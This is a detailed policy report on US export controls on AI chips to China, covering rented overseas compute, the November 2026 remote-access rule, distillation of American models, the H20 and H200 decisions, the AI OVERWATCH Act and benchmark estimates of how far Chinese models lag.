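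Western companies supplied capacity too. The British company Nscale has about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Under one deal, Tencent is to use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. Each is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the lease would provide over 12,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) in one place, compared with 2,400 H100s in the largest smuggled order with a known buyer.

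The total is hard to estimate because cloud companies rarely name their customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets upper and lower limits. For the upper limit, it starts with the roughly 20 million H100e that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025 and removes the chips whose owners do not rent them out, which leaves about 9 million. This limit is very loose, since most of the world's rented chips serve customers outside China. For the lower limit, it adds up the deals that journalists have confirmed.

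A comparison of two other counts gives a rough figure between these limits. ChinaTalk estimates that China has the use of about 2.7 million H100e, including chips it rents from Western cloud companies. Epoch AI counts only chips inside China:

Legal imports and Chinese production: 1.2 million H100e

Smuggled chips: 0.66 million H100e

Difference from ChinaTalk's total: 2.7 − 1.86 ≈ 0.8 million H100e

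ChinaTalk's own lower estimate of smuggling would make the difference about 1.05 million. Both figures also include every other disagreement between the two counts, which may be for different dates, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. But they suggest that renting gave China at least as much computing power as smuggling did.

ChinaTalk published a second estimate, of 2.8 million H100e, based on how many chips China's AI companies would need for the work they do. It is close to the first estimate but only weakly confirms it, because it appeared a day later and its author admits to a lot of guesswork.

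Renting has drawbacks for the customer. Tom's Hardware, reporting on Chinese companies' talks about renting Nvidia's new Rubin systems, notes that they would share capacity with others and depend on the operator's schedule. They would also have no chips left when the lease ended. Because the operator keeps the chips, Washington can stop renting more easily than it can stop other leaks in the controls. It can threaten to cut off an operator in Johor that needs more American chips, but it can do little about an H100 already running in Shenzhen.

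### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its remote-access rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November. Its stated purpose was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

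The rule does not declare renting to be an export. It regulates the chips in the data centre. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or in one of the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the speed measure that BIS has used since 2023. The H100 scores about 15,800:

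12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Operators cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that it applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and work as a unit. The rule also covers later changes of use. An operator that bought chips for European customers and then rented enough of them to a Chinese company to exceed the threshold would need a licence, even if it had bought them from someone else.

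Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Those that keep serving them without one may face restrictions on future chip purchases. The rule also includes claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because officials consider the risk of diversion higher than normal in those countries. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The rule exempts recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. It also formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

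### What 760 H100s can do

The threshold is low compared with the clusters on which leading developers train. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. On 760 of them the same run would take:

2,788,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,670 hours, or about five months

Training a model like LongCat 2.0, which took three times as much computation, would need about 15 months at the same speed per chip, which is too slow for a company trying to keep up with competitors.

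Post-training needs far less computing power than pre-training. Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, which 760 H100s could complete in about eight days. Answering users is also easy to divide among data centres, so a company could spread this work across unrelated operators and each could stay below the threshold. The rule is therefore likely to restrict large pre-training runs much more than post-training or small services.

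### Doubts about enforcement

The rule requires data centres, chipmakers and exporters to check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Owners can be very hard to trace, as C4ADS found with Megaspeed. A small new company that wants to rent 1,000 chips would attract less attention than Megaspeed did.

The exemption for recommendation systems creates another problem, because the same chips can rank videos and train language models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, clearly needs recommendation systems. An operator can easily see how many chips a customer is using but may not know what the chips are calculating. How well the exemption works will depend on what evidence BIS demands.

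Washington also needs other governments to help. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, further licence requirements or the blacklisting of local companies. In late November BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, and Malaysia told its data centres not to host or serve them. BIS had listed three of the seven under Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry said one of them, PT Megaspeed International, was not a Malaysian company and did not operate in Malaysia. Tan identifies it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

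### The cost to partner countries

Malaysia has a lot to lose from the new US rule on AI chips. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35.2 percent, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The industry has attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister nevertheless told operators to obey the rule. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore was still studying the details and describes the possible threat to the region's data-centre boom.

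A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one unnamed person's guess, and some of that capacity may never have been firm. The same source said that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity hoping for Chinese demand, and expected the profits to outweigh any penalty for not using it. A property consultant in Johor was less pessimistic, saying that investors had become more selective and that projects relying on Chinese customers might struggle to borrow.

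American companies are better placed, because the exemption lets them keep bringing chips into the five countries without a licence. They may take over sites that operators had planned for Chinese customers. This would limit Malaysia's losses but leave more of its computing industry under American control.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to four people cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Huawei cannot easily fill the resulting orders. If the rough estimate of 0.8 million H100e is right, replacing all the rented chips would take nearly a year of Huawei's production.

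### How one model learns from another

In the original form of distillation, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a commercial model usually see only the text it produces, so they use a simpler method. They send the teacher many questions, collect its answers, discard the bad ones and train the student to make the remaining answers more likely. For an answer of *n* tokens, training reduces this quantity:

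loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the student gives to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ is the probability it gives to the second token after seeing the first, and so on. The loss falls as the student gives the teacher's answer a higher probability. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and use the grades as rewards in trial-and-error learning.

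DeepSeek's R1 paper reports a test of how much training on a stronger model's outputs can achieve. The company trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The resulting model scored 72.6 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, close to R1's own 79.8 percent. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek instead trained by trial and error for more than 10,000 steps scored 47 percent. Learning from the stronger model was therefore more effective, and took less computing power, than having the smaller model discover how to reason by itself.

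Other abilities transfer less well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges were impressed at first, but more careful tests found little improvement on tasks that the training examples did not cover. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not its factual accuracy. Using a better base model helped more than adding examples.

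The two results are consistent because a few hundred thousand examples can teach a model how to set out a proof or fix a program if it already has most of the necessary knowledge, but they cannot replace what it learns from trillions of tokens in pre-training. A Chinese developer still needs enough chips to train a strong base model, and more to run the finished product. It also cannot copy an American model until that model is released. DeepSeek concluded in its own paper that going beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and more trial-and-error learning.

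### What American companies and officials have reported

In January 2025, soon after R1 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI made the accusation to Congress in February 2026. It said people linked to DeepSeek had gotten around its access restrictions by hiding where their requests came from, but did not say how many requests they had made.

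Anthropic published numbers later that month. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's own experiment give a sense of scale:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Multiple of 800,000 | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 16 | Programming and the use of software tools |
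| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 4 | Programming, tool use and operating a computer |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.2 | Reasoning and grading answers |

If the figures are right, MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough material to make a real difference to their models. They would have fewer useful examples than exchanges, though, because an agent may need dozens of exchanges to complete one programming task, and a developer would throw away many of the results.

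Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, argued in *How Much Does Distillation Really Matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that the 150,000 exchanges in the case against DeepSeek were too few to have had much effect. They could have mattered more if DeepSeek used them to grade answers, since accurate grades help a model learn by trial and error. Nobody outside the company knows how it used them.

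Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and information from partners. It did not release the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts or how much of the traffic was ordinary use or testing. Its figures may still be right, but Anthropic competes with all three companies and used the announcement to argue for chip controls, which is a reason to want independent evidence.

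In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly accused organisations, most of them Chinese, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials have rejected such claims. DeepSeek denies having copied OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by them. This makes copying hard to prove from a model's behaviour alone, because a model that phrases things like ChatGPT may have learned to do so from the public internet.

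### Closing off access to American models

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also barred foreign companies with majority Chinese ownership. In 2026 it added systems that look for patterns typical of distillation, stricter identity checks for some types of accounts, and changes intended to make Claude's answers less useful for training. It also began sharing its findings with other AI companies. OpenAI had already hidden the full reasoning of its models from users, who see only a summary.

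It is hard to detect and stop Chinese companies collecting American models' answers for training. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts come to fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could exceed in a few weeks. Limiting accounts more tightly or hiding more of a model's working also makes the product worse for honest customers. Nobody can take back the answers a Chinese company has already collected.

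In June 2026 the US government went much further, though for a different reason. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a Commerce Department order that required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, from the Mythos and Fable lines, to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. The apparent concern was the models' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off the models for everyone, and companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

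The withdrawal was temporary. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and offered Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. The June order therefore no longer keeps Anthropic's best models off the market, but it is unclear from their release whether the government dropped the licence requirement or the company met it.

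The episode showed that Washington can cut off access to a model within days, while its chip rules have taken months or years to have an effect. But Washington cut off nearly everyone, including American customers it did not want to restrict. A ban aimed only at Chinese users would face the same false accounts and resellers that Anthropic already faces.

### First signs of a slowdown

Several Chinese AI companies seemed to be slowing down by early December 2026. Z.AI, a Beijing developer of language models, was behind schedule, and Moonshot expected longer gaps between its releases. Tencent also had a delay, and growth at Alibaba's cloud business had slowed. This is what one would expect if the export controls had begun to constrain them.

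The November rule does not explain the timing of the delays very well. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February to get a licence, so most rented chips could still have been running when the delays appeared. A model that was late in November would also have been in development for months before the rule existed. The rule could have had some effect in advance, for example if operators refused new leases or customers put off long training runs that they might not be able to finish. Older shortages, including the lack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for Huawei's chips, could have caused delays on their own.

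Limits on distillation could produce the same symptoms. American companies tightened access to their models during 2026, so a developer that had relied on Claude's answers would have had to create more of its own training material. That takes time and more chips, because the developer has to generate and check the answers itself. A shortage of chips and a shortage of American outputs therefore make each other worse, and no one can tell from a late release date how much each contributed.

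Companies also release models late for ordinary reasons. A training run can go wrong, or a developer may hold back a model that would look weak beside a competitor's. Larger models take longer to train even when chips are plentiful. Moving to Chinese chips takes months of engineering, as DeepSeek found with V4, and some companies are moving partly because Beijing wants them to. Alibaba's figures are even harder to interpret, because a cloud business can grow more slowly when it lacks chips to rent out or when demand for them falls.

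More detailed evidence could separate some of these causes. If rented chips were the main problem, companies that trained abroad should suffer more than those with large clusters in China, and the worst delays should come after February. If distillation mattered more, new Chinese models should fall behind mostly in the skills that Anthropic says the companies were copying, such as programming and using software tools, but keep improving in areas that depend on pre-training. So far the evidence covers only four companies and a few weeks of news, and both causes may affect some of these companies.

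## The H20 and H200, and the changes of policy in Washington and Beijing

In the year from January 2025, the US government announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and then dropped it. It also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, allowed them again, and then agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20. Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy either chip. It relented a little in August 2026, but by November Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China. For most of the year after July 2025, Beijing did more than Washington to keep these two chips out of China.

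### The AI Diffusion Rule and the H20

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule let close allies import chips freely, kept countries such as China all but barred, and imposed licensing and quantity limits on everyone else. For most countries in between, the limit through 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP):

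790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) cites the analyst Timothy B. Lee, who warned that these countries would eventually buy from China to avoid the paperwork. Lee thought the rule suited a world in which transformative AI arrives within three to five years. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule stifled innovation, strained diplomatic relations and put American companies at a disadvantage.

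Meanwhile, Washington had tightened its controls on China itself. On 9 April officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay below the 2023 thresholds. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. Trump defended the reversal in August by calling the chip obsolete, but he ignored its fast memory.

Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales to China. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

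### What the H200 rule requires

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 has the H100's processor with more and faster memory. Its total processing performance of about 15,800 is more than three times the 2023 rule's limit of 4,800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into its regulations on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds the TPP limit at about 36,000.

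The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore cannot design a new chip to fit these limits, as it did with the A800, H800 and H20. BIS limits the quantity as well:

shipments to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × shipments to customers in the United States

A chip made only for China, such as the H20, would have a limit of zero. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

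Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still reviews direct shipments from there to China under a presumption of denial. The chips therefore had to pass through the United States, where the government could collect a 25 percent tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

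The quantity limit does a poor job of protecting the American lead. It applies to each model separately, so China could buy half as many H200s as American customers had bought and half as many MI325Xs too. It also doesn't account for the compute China already has. BIS's stated goal was weaker than that of Sullivan, who in 2022 had wanted "as large of a lead as possible". BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to ensure that the buyer's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States, a standard China would meet even with 90 percent of American compute.

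### What the sales could have added

By mid-May 2026 Washington had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies. Each company's allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent (H100e), so if all ten had an allowance of that size:

10 × 100,000 = 1 million H100e

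Huawei will probably produce only about 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that China had about 1.86 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so the full allowances would have raised its total by more than half. The allowances would also have reduced the American advantage from about seven to one to about five to one if American companies had bought no more chips in the meantime. Because those companies were buying heavily, the advantage would have stayed above five to one.

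Allowing the H200 could also have cut the speed gap between the best Nvidia chips and those China could buy to about a seventh of its size, based on figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues.

### How Beijing restricted purchases

After Washington allowed sales of the H20 again, Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy it, citing security, and Nvidia stopped making it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown features, and it pointed to proposals in Congress to track exported chips. Those proposals, meant to help enforce the controls, had given Beijing a reason, or at least a pretext, to refuse the chips.

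The H200 met the same resistance, and no Chinese company had bought one by mid-May 2026. Trump said this was "because they chose not to". Brookings concluded in June that American companies had no share of China's AI chip market and no prospect of regaining their old position.

The first of those claims was soon out of date. In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had licences but deliveries were negligible. Beijing then began to grant import licences case by case, and in August the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent. Most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not power them. A hundred thousand H200s would need about 125 megawatts, assuming the 1.25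 kilowatts per chip of a large H100 cluster.

At the end of August Nvidia was forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). But *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips there in its third quarter, which ended in October. The Hopper generation includes the H200. Nvidia probably left Chinese sales out of its forecast because it could not count on them.

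At an illustrative $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s. Together they would have about 44 percent of the computing speed of all the H20s China had bought, for about 13 percent of the money. The true number of chips could be lower if the price was higher or included other equipment. China still probably gained a useful amount of compute in one quarter, though 96,000 chips is less than a tenth of the possible million.

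Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said on 17 November that the company would stop selling H200s in China. Jensen Huang had stepped down the week before, and the government had just released its rule on remote access to chips. The timing suggests that Nvidia had become more worried about political and legal risk, but it does not prove that this was the reason. Huang has since returned. Faisal wrote on 4 December that the sales were still stopped, although Washington continued to allow them case by case.

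### Rare earths and the trade truce

China also controls an input that the United States needs. It refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used to make the powerful magnets in car motors, missiles and factory machinery. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. Some carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks. Negotiators agreed a truce in May and, in June, a plan for carrying it out. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the agreement on magnets.

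A similar exchange followed in the autumn. On 29 September BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. This would have made it harder for a listed company to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which would have covered some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The American foreign direct product rule covers chips made in Taiwan in much the same way.

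Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met on 30 October, and the two governments then suspended these new rules for a year. China kept the licences it had introduced in April. Washington had suspended a measure against evasion to avert a shortage that Beijing was threatening to cause. China can therefore threaten shortages in response to new American controls, which gives American officials a reason to hesitate even over controls they expect to work.

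The H200 decision looks less like a successful trade. Beijing barely used the permission, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not a major topic when Trump and Xi met in May 2026. Chinese negotiators had earlier asked for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which would help Huawei make more chips, whereas finished Nvidia chips compete with Huawei's.

### The case for selling

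According to Lawfare, the Trump administration sees a choice between earning billions from Chinese customers and leaving the market to Chinese chipmakers. It expects Chinese developers to keep writing software for Nvidia's chips if they can buy them. Huawei would then have fewer customers and less revenue, and China would remain dependent on chips a generation behind the best. Nvidia would earn most of the money from these sales, and the Treasury would collect 25 percent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

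Beijing's behaviour suggests that the theory has some merit. Triolo, quoted by Brookings, writes that large H200 purchases could slow the adoption of Chinese chips and weaken cloud companies' incentive to adapt their software to those chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also have a commercial reason to prefer Nvidia, because Huawei competes with them in cloud computing and AI. If Beijing had left the choice to them, they might well have become as dependent on Nvidia as Washington hoped.

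But the Chinese government could see the plan. Lutnick had said on television in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. A government that wants its own chip industry has good reason to refuse American chips, even if its companies would like to buy them.

### The case against selling

Opponents reply that compute is the input China lacks most, so selling it relieves the shortage the controls are meant to create. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter limits, cites Lin Junyang, one of Alibaba's AI leads. Lin said American compute might be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours" (10 to 100 times). That is well above the national ratio of about seven to one in Epoch AI's figures, so Lin may have been comparing individual companies.

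FDD Action also argues that American customers should not have to wait behind Chinese ones. The chips Nvidia makes for China use memory and factory capacity that are scarce everywhere, and BIS accepted the point when it required exporters to certify that American orders would not suffer. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also opposes selling these chips to China.

Which side is right depends partly on what limits Huawei. If Huawei could make many more chips but lacked buyers, H200 sales would take revenue from it. But in 2026 the shortage of HBM limits its production, and it can probably sell every good chip it makes. An H200 sold to ByteDance therefore adds to China's compute without taking much revenue from Huawei. The argument for selling is stronger over a longer period, because developers' software habits matter more, but those habits will form only if developers expect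 to keep getting the chips.

### What doubt about future supply does

Suppose a Chinese company can spend *c* now on adapting its software to Huawei's chips. If it does not, and Washington later cuts off American chips, it will lose *L*. It should prepare if:

probability of a cut-off × *L* > *c*

If a cut-off would cost a Chinese company five times as much as preparing for one, the company should prepare if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 20 percent. The H20 ban made a chance that high easy to believe, and lifting the ban three months later did not make another ban seem less likely. A seller can remove the buyer's reason to prepare only by convincing the buyer that supply is almost certain.

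On-and-off sales can give a rival both chips and a strong incentive to replace them. Buyers that doubt their future supply can buy chips while preparing to do without them, as Chinese companies did before April 2025, when they rushed to buy H20s. A settled ban creates the same incentive but blocks legal purchases, so the rival gets fewer chips. Dependable sales provide more chips but weaken the incentive to replace them.

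Beijing gave up most of the H200s it could have had in the second opening, which makes sense if it feared that its companies would stop preparing once they had them. Brookings compares this with China's treatment of foreign payment cards. China excluded Visa and Mastercard from domestic payments in the early 2000s, although they had better networks than the local company, UnionPay. It lost a World Trade Organization case in 2012 but did not license Mastercard until 2020, by which time UnionPay had caught up.

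Chips are a harder case because Chinese chipmakers still lack EUV lithography machines, which only one foreign company can make, while UnionPay needed no such equipment. Shutting out American chips deprives China of computing power every year until its own industry catches up, and nobody knows how long that will take.

It is hard to say how much Washington's policy changes influenced Beijing. Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency since long before the H20 ban, but until then it had let companies import Nvidia's chips in large numbers. It turned against the H20 within months of Washington's ban and reversal, which suggests that doubts about supply mattered. But Huawei's chips were also improving, and Lutnick's remarks gave Beijing another reason to refuse the H20.

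### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would fix in law

Congress has tried to make the policy harder to reverse. In December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) describes the bill as giving Congress oversight of chip exports similar to its oversight of arms sales. The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, despite criticism from the White House's AI adviser.

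The version introduced in the Senate that April, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), would have cancelled existing licences. It would have required officials to refuse every application for a chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, with no end date, and to refuse chips with a performance density of 21 or more. The H200, at about 15,800 and 19.4, would have fallen below both limits. Chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 faced much lower limits, which would have kept Nvidia from designing another chip to fit under the higher ones.

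For the less advanced chips, Congress would have received the application and proposed licence 30 days before approval. This group included the H20, because the bill counted memory bandwidth, which the 2023 rule had ignored. Officials would also have had to certify that each sale would not harm the American lead in total installed computing power. This test was closer to Sullivan's aim than the H200 rule's quantity limit. The bill did not settle the dependence argument, but told the Commerce Department to determine whether China would reduce its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips, and to report to Congress. It would have paused all licences until shortly after Congress received the report.

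Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, had it added to the Senate's annual defence bill in July. By then, its ban on the most advanced chips would last 18 months (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Banks says this would write Trump's own policy into law, though Trump had suggested in August 2025 that he might allow a slower Blackwell chip. Faisal reports that the version under negotiation would also address remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

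Nvidia had lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the previous year's defence bill. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing that bill and was now saying it supported the new one. Tim Scott endorsed the act and two other chip measures that day for the defence bill, which was still pending on 5 December.

If Congress enacts the 18-month ban in December, it will last until about June 2028. Chinese companies could not legally buy Blackwells before then, but they would know when Washington might reconsider. The act would do less to settle the status of the H200, the chip whose treatment has recently changed most. Officials would still decide each application, and Congress would gain a chance to block the licences they approved, so Chinese buyers would have even less reason to rely on those licences.

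## How far behind China is, and how much the controls explain

The United States has added about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, yet the best Chinese models are only about four to eight months behind the best released American models. The lag can be this short because chips and training methods improve so fast that a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute can reach the leader's present level within about a year. The export controls probably account for a few months of the lag at most, but they have a larger effect on how much AI China can run.

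### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the AI compute added since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI relied mainly on customs records, which cover most of the supply because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and added an estimate of Chinese production. The gap is still growing. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

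China's share is higher, at about 18 percent, if one simply counts chips. Its average chip is therefore about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere:

(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.51

Customs records show which country a shipment reached, but not who uses the chips. If ByteDance rents a cluster in Malaysia, the chips count as Malaysian. Smuggling distorts the records too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

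ChinaTalk estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100e, including rented and smuggled chips, with a wide range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate is roughly 14 percent of the world's compute and would make the American advantage closer to five to one. A reader of the newsletter pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that is for 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.86 million for chips inside China.

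The ratio can also be expressed as time. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If American capacity has grown at the same rate, a sevenfold gap puts China about 20 months behind:

log(7) ÷ log(3.3) ≈ 1.6 years

China is further behind in the size of its largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

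### How CAISI arrived at eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in computer security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

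An average of the nine scores would be misleading, because some of the tests are much harder than others. CAISI instead used a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI gives models more credit for solving hard questions than easy ones. It rates each model on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. CAISI then fitted one trend line to the best American models over time and another to the best Chinese ones, and measured the gap between the lines in months.

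These are some of the scores behind the ratings (percent correct):

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
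| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4 Pro looks level or nearly level with the American models on the first two tests, but it is far behind on the last three. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means that its odds of solving a given task are about 13 times as high. If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time. But if V4 Pro solves a task 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 can do only about nine percentage points better. A test that is easy for both models therefore shows a small gap even when one of them is many months ahead.

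Two of the nine tests were not public. CAISI built PortBench itself, and ARC Prize shows its semi-private ARC-AGI-2 questions to only a few outsiders. Private tests matter because a developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. It did worse on several tests that DeepSeek had not reported. DeepSeek may have tuned the model to well-known benchmarks, or it may just have published the results that looked best.

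CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick tests because they made China look weak. But the weighting still affects the result. Each of the five subjects counts equally, and security and abstract reasoning have only one test each. Those two tests and PortBench together carry half the weight, and V4 Pro did worst on those three. The three mathematics tests, on which it did best, share a fifth of the weight. CAISI also had to estimate the security score from a sample of the questions.

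A single rating summarizes V4 Pro poorly because its performance is so uneven. In mathematics it matched or beat Opus 4.6 and was at most a couple of months behind, but in security it was much further behind. Someone who cares mainly about mathematics could reasonably reject the eight-month figure. CAISI is also part of the department that writes the export controls, so outsiders have reason to want its private tests repeated elsewhere. But CAISI published its scores and method, and other measurements are fairly similar.

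### Other measures of the lag

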